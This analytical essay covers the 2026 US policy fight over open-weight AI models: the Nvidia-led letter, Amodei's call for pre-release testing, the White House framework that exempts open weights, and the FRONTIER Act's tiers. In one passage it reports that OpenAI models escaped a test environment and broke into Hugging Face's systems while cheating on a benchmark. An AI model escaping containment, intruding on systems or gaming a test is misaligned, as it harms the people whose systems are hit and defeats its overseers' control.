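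They also argued that open weights give customers more control, because a company that runs a model itself can keep its data private, adapt the model to its needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. Anthropic's customers had seen the danger of such dependence in June, when Anthropic disabled two models worldwide because of an export order.

These are good reasons to want open models, but they count against testing only if testing would prevent or seriously delay their release.

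The signatories wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They argued that outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models, they wrote, can be stolen, be misused or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure."

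The last argument is sound but incomplete. If thousands of businesses depend on one model, a single flaw or outage can affect them all. But several competing closed models would also reduce this risk, and a very popular open model could become a single point of failure too, because its developer could not correct every copy.

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they said prohibition was the wrong response. They did not say what a developer should do if it found before release that a particular model was dangerous.

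### What a signature means

The signatories asked policymakers to expand access to computing power, fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models." They praised evaluation and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They did not directly address government testing before release, whether voluntary or compulsory.

A company could therefore sign the letter and still send its next model to CAISI. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed while they had agreements to give the center early access to their models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* had described these agreements in May.

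The phrase "premature restrictions" could cover a compulsory test, especially if a bad result would block the release. The signatories also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." That could mean only harm that has already happened, which would make every safety rule that applies before release premature. It could also include a dangerous ability shown in a laboratory, and a test before release is one of the best ways to demonstrate one. This ambiguity may have helped the letter attract companies that disagree about regulation.

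### Who signed

Nvidia published the letter on July 24 with 25 signatories, and Huang promoted it in his first post on X. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) identified Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI and Reflection as the model developers among them. Nvidia also publishes its own models. The other signatories included software companies, computer makers, security firms and investors. Tom's Hardware added that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model, though Meta's newest model at the time, Muse Spark, was closed.

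The letter had 32 signatories by July 25, including OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives a total of 235 by August 2. A later copy on Microsoft's website has about 270 names, including Amazon, Google and SpaceX.

Most of the later signatories do not train leading models. Spotify, DoorDash and Zoom, for example, are more likely to be customers. The long list shows that many businesses want open models to remain available, but it is weak evidence of how many developers object to testing.

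### Openness as a form of testing

The signatories' point about outside scrutiny can also be used to argue against government testing, since a small government team may seem unnecessary if thousands of people can examine a model once its weights are public. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Huang similarly said that outside researchers can inspect open models, expose their weaknesses and build defenses.

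Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued in Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026) that anyone who has an open model can test it directly, whereas someone using a closed model through its developer's service has to work around filters and other limits. He is right about ordinary researchers, but CAISI can avoid much of this problem because closed developers give it versions with fewer safeguards.

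Public scrutiny does find things that official testers miss, but only after release.

The signatories compared open models to open-source software, whose users benefit when strangers find and repair flaws. The comparison works when the user is the potential victim. If a planted instruction can make a model leak passwords, a business running that model will want the corrected version. But the comparison fails when the user is the attacker, because someone who downloaded a model for its ability to write attack code has no reason to install an update that removes that ability.

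Programmers can read source code, but nobody can learn what a model will do just by reading its billions of weights. Researchers have to experiment with the model, and they may need specialist knowledge to recognize a dangerous answer. Public scrutiny is therefore a poor replacement for testing before release, though it is a useful addition and can help testers design better tests for the next model.

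### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on July 27, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good.

Amodei's greatest concern was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so banning American companies from using published Chinese models would not help. His second concern was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems, meaning they would pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open-weight models were potentially riskier in this respect, because safeguards are hard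 to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them after release. A ban on use by American businesses would not help here either, since the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposed three measures instead. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and act against industrial-scale distillation. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to undergo safety testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He spoke favorably of proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

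This position partly answers the fairness objection, because the duty would depend on what a model can do, not on whether its developer publishes the weights. Amodei also wanted testing to determine whether openness adds risk, instead of having lawmakers assume that it does. He mentioned research, some of it Anthropic's, that might make open-weight models safer.

Amodei's reply did not specify how capable a model must be to require testing, who would test it or what would happen if it did badly, which are among the details an open-weight developer would most want to know. If a bad result could block publication, his plan would amount to a ban on releasing particular models, even though he opposes banning open weights as a category. MacCarthy, who supports government review, had openly accepted that consequence.

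Amodei called compulsory testing "close to a consensus," which seems too optimistic. Many companies praise evaluation, but the signatories had not endorsed a legal duty, and the American program remained voluntary. He also conceded that testing would work only if it were global and China's government took part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. His concession partly supports the objection that national testing is futile, though such testing could still stop an American company from being the first to release a model with a dangerous ability.

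### Attackers and defenders

Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

A security breach that month gave both sides evidence. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, closed commercial models refused to help. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* recounted that the company instead used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, running on its own computers, to examine more than 17,000 actions. Nvidia concluded that defenders need models they can run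 and adapt themselves.

The case shows that closed models can cause serious harm and that safeguards can get in a defender's way during an emergency. But looser safeguards also help attackers. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attack code. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* adds that Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to run such a model, which most corporate security teams lack.

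Developers can also give defenders early access to a model without releasing it to everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Mythos, although such programs leave out defenders whom the developer does not select. The Hugging Face case therefore supports giving defenders capable models, but it is a weak argument against testing those models before release.

Amodei's own example was biology, where defenders may have a much harder task than in cybersecurity. A model that finds a security flaw can often help repair it. He feared that a sufficiently capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense could take years to develop and distribute. An open model might speed up the design of a vaccine, but it cannot make the doses or vaccinate people. The signatories discussed cyberattacks but did not address this problem.

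Amodei wanted testing before release to settle such questions. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker or a defender with a task, but whether defenders gain the advantage also depends on how quickly people install software patches or produce vaccines, which no test of the model can measure.

### Who stood to gain

Supporters of open weights accused the closed laboratories of wanting protection from competitors. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. Huang said some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage."

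*The New York Times* also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. This does not necessarily contradict Amodei's denial, since restrictions on chips or distillation differ from a ban on open weights. The claim that laboratories had repeatedly proposed a ban would contradict his denial if Anthropic was one of them, but the source did not name any.

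Anthropic stood to gain from some of what Amodei proposed. It sells access to closed models, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and officials had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology. Chip controls and action against distillation would mainly hurt its competitors. Compulsory testing would apply to Anthropic too, though the company had worked with CAISI since 2024 and could adapt more easily than a newcomer.

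Anthropic had also supported a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without these provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic's support for rules that it would also have to follow is some evidence that its motives aren't purely protectionist, although such rules can still burden smaller rivals more.

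The signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, and Huang told Axios that free AI "should be great for chips." Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to rely less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips, so users of open models could become more important customers. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, expected Chinese competition to lower prices.

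OpenAI's interests were more mixed. It earns most of its money from closed models and had warned officials about the risks of powerful open-weight ones. But it publishes open weights too, and Forlini suggested it feared that the government could end up deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, and evidently saw no conflict between that and signing the letter.

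These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they do not show which policy is better. Nvidia would profit from open models even if they were safe, and Anthropic would profit from chip controls even if its fears about China were justified.

### What open-weight developers have said about testing

Nvidia has praised testing in general terms. When it launched its Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, it wrote that openness should come with "rigorous evaluation and rapid remediation," and it asked governments to help pay for evaluation tools. It did not say who should evaluate a model or whether the evaluation should happen before release.

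In June, Huang had told the Associated Press that AI needs some regulation and safety standards, but that officials should be very specific about a risk before imposing export controls (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). A month later, he said companies should test powerful models and fix them quickly instead of restricting access from the outset. He also said Anthropic should offer Mythos to everyone as a service. This advice suits closed models better than open ones such as Nvidia's, because a developer cannot fix the copies other people already have.

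Delangue came closest to endorsing government scrutiny. In his June interview, he said it was fair for the American government to seek more transparency about what the leading laboratories' models can do, but he wanted to spare start-ups and universities, which lack those laboratories' legal and policy staff. He also argued for treating open models differently, partly because most are small and the most dangerous abilities are concentrated in the closed laboratories' models.

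Delangue and Amodei agree more than their companies' positions on the letter suggest, since both would concentrate on the most capable models and spare small developers. An exemption for all open models, however, would cover a large one such as Moonshot's K3, while one based on ability might not. Moonshot released K3 less than a month after Delangue's interview. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model yet, according to Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*.

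Meta had said in June that it hoped to sign a testing agreement with CAISI. Mistral had accepted the EU's code, which includes testing and reporting duties, a year earlier. Reflection and Arcee do not appear to have taken a public position on government testing. Reflection has close ties to the government, having agreed in May to supply models to the US national laboratories (Axios, *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*, 2026). It published the weights of a model called Beam on October 16 (Deutscher, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*, 2026), but it is unclear whether any government body tested Beam first.

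### After the letter

The administration backed away from sanctions and trade bans for now and turned to making American models more competitive, The Decoder reported, citing *The New York Times*. In early August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that officials were still negotiating possible limits on the use of Chinese models. In November the administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The plan would cover DoorDash, one of the signatories.

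In August, the White House exempted open-weight models from its voluntary testing framework, which gave American developers more than the signatories had explicitly asked for.

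## The White House decision of August 2026 to exempt open-weight models

On August 4, 2026, White House officials met technology companies to go over a new framework for testing advanced AI models before release. The officials said it would not cover open-weight models, according to people who knew about the meeting. American open-weight developers therefore had no request for testing to refuse under the framework.

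The framework implements an executive order that President Trump signed in June. The order is public, but the White House has kept the framework secret, so most accounts of its contents rely on unnamed sources.

### The order of June 2

Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shortly after the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. It gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a review process. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only an advisory role. The process works as follows:

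1. The agencies build a classified benchmark for hacking ability and choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model."
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
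4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but these steps best suit a developer that releases a model in stages. The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, and the public may wait longer. A developer that uploads its weights for everyone on launch day has no trusted-partner stage, though it could add one, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

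The order makes the government's access subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, disclosure and the risk of misuse by insiders. Developers who fear for their trade secrets worry mainly about these issues, but the order leaves the details to the framework. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

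The order's section on testing does not authorize any compulsory license or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model, and "publication" presumably includes uploading weights. But the clause only limits what officials can do under that section. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its separate export-control powers against two of Anthropic's models.

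### What officials showed the companies

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Most of the known details came from a meeting the next day. The table compares the order with what sources told Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*.

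| | June order | August framework, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
| Open weights | No mention | Outside the framework, which does not restrict open models after release |
| Government access | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, preferably to a version close to launch |
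| Officials in charge | NSA director decides which models qualify | Officials from several offices carry out the review |
| Protection of the model | Terms left to the framework | High-security storage, limits on employees' access, detailed logs of who uses the model |

Three people also described the exemption to Politico, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and two described it to Reuters, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. Some of these may be the same people. But a White House official later told WIRED that the framework would probably include open models in the coming months, which implies that it did not yet include them. 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese account of WIRED's report, gives the official's remarks. The exemption is therefore fairly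 well established, although its exact wording is not.

The reported definition does not settle whether an American company should submit a model that it first offers only as a hosted service and makes open-weight soon afterward. Moonshot released Kimi K3 this way, publishing the weights more than a week after the hosted service began. It is also unclear whether the NSA director, who decides under the order which models are covered, could still designate an open one.

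It is also unclear which employees the limits on access cover. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took the limits to mean that a developer's own staff might have to stop using the model or use it less during the review. That would burden developers much more than a late launch, because they use their unreleased models in their own work. But the order mentions insider risk only in connection with the government's access, so the limits may apply to government employees instead.

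Even developers of closed models may not know whether the framework covers them, because officials did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." Ramkumar (2026) writes in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while Meta and SpaceX might not.

### The case for the exemption

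Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the exemption in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues mainly that open and closed models have different lifecycles. Testers can examine roughly what a closed developer's customers will use, whereas people who download an open-weight model soon turn it into thousands of variants. A federal test of the original could be out of date within days, and users might still treat it as government approval.

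The possibility that others will modify an open-weight model after release is a good reason not to certify it as safe, but a much weaker reason not to test it. Testers can address this by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as they can make it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and a serious finding about the original model remains relevant after variants appear.

Oktenli also argued that compulsory testing would push the government toward licensing, favor companies that can afford months of legal work, and help China by making American open models slower and more expensive to release. These objections are weak against a voluntary review of up to 30 days, since a small developer could decline it. They would matter more if the review became compulsory in practice.

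He preferred to test the systems in which people use a model. A model connected to passwords, a web browser and a live network can do more damage than one that is only stored in an online repository, and his proposal would put the burden on whoever makes those connections. This would help a bank use an open-weight model safely, but it would not stop a criminal who sets up the same model at home, because the criminal would not submit the system for testing.

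Another argument for the exemption is industrial policy. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that, after the alarm over Chinese models, the administration might want more American ones for people to download. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. If that was their reasoning, the exemption is consistent with it, because it gives American open-weight developers a small advantage over their closed competitors, who may have to wait up to a month before release.

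An explicit exemption makes a difference only for an open model good enough at hacking to cross a capability threshold, which is the kind of model a government would most want to see before anyone could download it. Supporters could also point out that open models were less dangerous at the time, as the July tests of Kimi K3 had shown for hacking, but a threshold would have left such models out without an exemption.

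### The case against it

The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because defenders need early access at least as much when a model is open. Early access under the order is meant to give the government and its trusted partners time to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers get an equally capable model. The order created a clearinghouse to coordinate this work.

Some critics thought the exemption would help China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost." This would most likely happen because testing would delay American closed models while Chinese open models were released on schedule. But American open models would gain the same advantage, so the objection is more to the delay than to the exemption.

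As Nolan observed, the framework leaves out the models that most worry US officials, the open-weight releases of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. But adding open models to a voluntary American scheme would hardly have brought in Chinese companies. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3, and that any limits on the use of Chinese models were a separate dispute. The US government has far more influence over American developers, and the exemption gives up some of that influence.

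Despite the exemption, an American developer can still ask CAISI to examine an open-weight model before release, because the center's own testing agreements are separate from the framework and do not exclude such models. The framework's statement about open models after release means only that the framework itself imposes no restrictions. The government could still use other laws.

### Models that look government-approved

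Nolan reports that some open-weight developers feared the exemption would hurt them because customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, or what it would mean if they did.

Some administration officials had the same worry. According to 凤凰网, they feared a double standard in which businesses would hesitate to use open models that lacked the recognition given to closed ones, even if they were cheaper. That could discourage American companies from developing open models, even though the exemption was meant to support them. The officials also recognized that a 30-day test could slow development.

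Banks have to justify their choice of suppliers to regulators, so they could plausibly treat a federal test as a sign of quality. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* raised this possibility. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File*, banks and merchants will probably ask whether a model was eligible for review, whether its developer submitted it, and what changed afterward. An open-weight developer would have to answer no to the first question, even if its model was safe.

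There is little evidence so far that customers have changed suppliers because of the government review. The government does not issue a public certificate, and the administration has not explained which results, if any, developers may disclose. A federal test of a model's hacking ability also reveals little about whether it will handle a bank's payments safely. But customers may overlook these limits, and salespeople for closed models have an incentive to mention the review.

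The complaint suggests that some open-weight developers would like the option of being tested, especially if their competitors can advertise their own tests. The government could let open-weight developers volunteer while keeping testing optional for everyone.

### How voluntary the review is

Companies can legally ignore the framework. The order sets no penalties, and no public report found so far describes the government punishing a company for skipping this review. But industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later.

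A company that stays out of the framework may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner for other companies' models, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces."

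Executives had also just seen that the government could limit access to new models without using the framework. The Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June and lifted them only when Anthropic agreed to add safeguards against the misuse of Fable 5 for hacking, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. At about the same time, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a few American organizations that the White House had approved. Neither company had to go through formal licensing, but both needed the government's cooperation to sell their newest models widely.

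Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called the result a "de facto licensing regime," according to Nolan. Two months later, Conner (2026) wrote of a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*. "Licensing" probably overstates the framework, because a license is required by law. But the term better fits the events of June, when a company that disagreed with the government could lose most of its market overnight.

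The exemption relieves open-weight developers of much of this pressure, though a company that wants federal contracts still has reason to cooperate. It also leaves them more exposed if something goes wrong. Unlike a closed developer that took part in testing, an open-weight developer cannot say that officials examined its model before launch unless it made its own arrangements with CAISI.

### Secrecy and the lawsuit

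The order requires the agencies to keep the benchmarking process classified but does not classify the framework, which the White House chose not to publish. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios. Axios pointed out in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that companies outside the August 4 meeting had to guess at the rules.

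In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy strengthens the largest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Smaller and open-source companies had mostly been absent from the government's discussions, although Fortune reported "a variety of smaller companies" at the August meeting.

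The favoritism complaint is persuasive even if officials did not intend to favor anyone. A company that knows the rules can plan its launch around a 30-day review and prepare the right version of its model, while a start-up that has not seen them cannot tell whether its next model will qualify or whether publishing the weights will keep it outside the scheme.

*SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the need to keep revising the document. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. His argument is better than theirs, because developers who knew the test questions could train their models to do badly on them, but publishing the definition of a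 covered model or the confidentiality rules would not create that risk. The government can also publish revisions as it makes them.

On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) requested records under the Freedom of Information Act from the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The group wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). It sued all four agencies on September 1, and its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order faster processing of its requests.

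The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The lawsuit concerns only access to records, so even if Protect Democracy wins, the court will not decide whether the exemption is lawful or wise. The records might still show how officials defined open models and why they exempted them.

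### American review before British testing

The administration also wanted to test American models before Britain did. On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

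A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies." Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to UK AISI, and said only a set of American organizations could use the model while the company coordinated wider access with the government.

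The request shows how much influence the administration had under a voluntary scheme. UK AISI also relies on developers' consent, so a company that wants to please both governments has to let the US test first. If each government takes several weeks, testing one after the other could delay a launch by much more than 30 days, unless the UK tests after release.

Once an American developer publishes a model's weights, UK AISI can download them without asking the company or the US government. The White House could control the order of testing only before publication, and under the reported exemption the framework gives it no role at that stage. It is unclear whether officials would still object if an American open-weight developer went to UK AISI first.

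### Did lobbying cause the exemption?

Supporters of open weights had plenty of access to the administration just before the August meeting. Nvidia published the letter against restricting open models on July 24. The next week, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Mitchell. Bessent's department was one of those responsible for designing the framework. Axios reported that Nvidia staff then attended the August 4 meetings, where open models came up.

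Huang visited in the last few days before the deadline, so he may have influenced the exemption, but nobody has published what he asked for or an earlier draft that included open models. If the exemption was already in the draft before his visit, he may have had little to do with it. The companies known to have commented on the draft before the deadline were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose strongest models are closed.

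Any of three other factors could have led to the exemption without help from Nvidia. Trump had long opposed regulation that he thought would help China, many officials wanted American alternatives to Chinese open models, and the best open models were still behind the best closed ones. The public record shows that lobbyists had an interest in the decision and an opportunity to influence it, but not that they caused it. Earlier drafts and meeting records would be much better evidence.

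### Whether the exemption will last

Officials presented the exemption as provisional from the start. At the August 4 meeting, they told companies they were considering whether to add open models to the framework, according to Mitchell. About a week later, the White House official quoted by WIRED said open models would come under it once they matched the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

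No public report found as of early December 2026 shows that the White House has made this change or published the framework. Meta and Reflection each released an open-weight model in October, but it is not known whether officials considered either one capable enough to qualify.

Whether open-weight models will face testing depends on whether the threshold stays where it was in August. If officials keep comparing open models with Mythos and GPT-5.6, American open-weight developers will probably reach that level soon, since GLM-5.3 could already build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos could. But if "state-of-the-art" means the best models available at the time, the threshold will rise with each new closed model, and an open model could become far more dangerous than Mythos without ever reaching it.

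## Bills in Congress that would make testing or audits compulsory

The White House review is voluntary, and in August 2026 it left out open-weight models. Some members of Congress want binding rules. Their most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to both open-weight and closed models. It does not include government testing before release, but an older Senate bill does.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

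Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The bill grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the new bill, writes that more than 200 state legislators had opposed that draft because it would have overridden state laws.

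The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. It sorts their developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, including those of affiliated companies. Each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
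|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed organization to judge whether the framework is good enough |

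Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill was aimed at "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and not at start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion, earn nothing and escape the strictest duties. It would also escape the middle tier. Open-weight developers may benefit from this more than others because they give their models away. Meta would not benefit, since its advertising revenue counts toward the revenue test.

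The computing threshold could exempt more open-weight models than the revenue test does. It is ten times the EU's, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, one of the strongest American open-weight models, may fall outside the bill as a result. The model would need about 400 trillion tokens of training text to reach the threshold, probably far more than Meta used, though this estimate is rough because later training also counts toward the total. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it. King wants Congress to allow both, and to have the bill also cover models based on their scores on dangerous-capability benchmarks.

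### What has to happen before the weights go online

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open weights. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes uploading the weights. The developer must publish a report on the model before or at the time of deployment, but no official has to read the report first, and there is no waiting period.

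The bill also lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first offers a model as a hosted service and later publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, would then need a second report. The White House framework, as sources described it, left this case unclear.

The report must include the results of any risk assessments the developer carried out under its safety framework, but only large developers must have a framework. A smaller developer could apparently comply by listing details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, without testing it for dangerous abilities.

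Large developers would have to explain in a written framework how they set risk thresholds, assess each model against them and decide whether to release it, and then follow that framework. If a company's framework promises to withhold a model that crosses a threshold, releasing that model would be illegal. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $1 million per day. Each company would thus decide which models it must withhold, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and could make them demanding. A closed developer could end its violation by withdrawing the model, but it is unclear when an open-weight developer's violation would end.

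Very large developers would also be reviewed by a licensed verification organization, which would have to report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company would have 14 days to respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have a week to judge the response. The reports are not tied to release dates, so a company could publish weights between two of them. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, but the bill would not require developers to announce a release in advance.

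The government could stop a release directly only in an emergency. If the commerce secretary concluded that a catastrophe was threatening, the secretary could halt work on the model or block its release, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. An order issued before the weights were uploaded could keep them private. After the upload, an order would extend to modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so anyone else with a copy could keep using it.

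### How the bill deals with the developers' objections

The bill offers considerable protection for trade secrets. Developers can redact their published reports, though they must send the government an unredacted copy. They can also require the annual auditor to read documents on company premises, and can forbid note-taking. The verifiers' reports to the government are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

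The bill leaves less room for the argument that a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find publicly, but only from a source "other than a foundation model." A developer could therefore point to a textbook but not to DeepSeek. Another clause makes this less clear. It counts help with a weapon as a risk only if that help "is not publicly available," and a lawyer could argue that a downloadable Chinese model makes the help publicly available. Since the futility objection depends on this comparison with other models, Congress would do well to clarify the wording.

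Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if lives were in imminent danger. The deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident, but an open-weight developer may never learn of it. Reportable incidents include unauthorized modification of weights, which presumably excludes changes that an open license permits. They also include "loss of control" of a model, which the bill does not define. The term probably refers to a model acting against its developer's wishes, but a cautious open-weight developer might want the bill to state that explicitly.

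Unlike SB 1047, the FRONTIER Act creates no special liability for what other people do with modified copies of a model. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. King describes this as a limit on new state laws, but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, lists California's SB 53, which is already in force, among the laws targeted. States could still enforce laws that do not single out AI developers, so ordinary negligence suits would remain possible.

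### Proposals in the Senate

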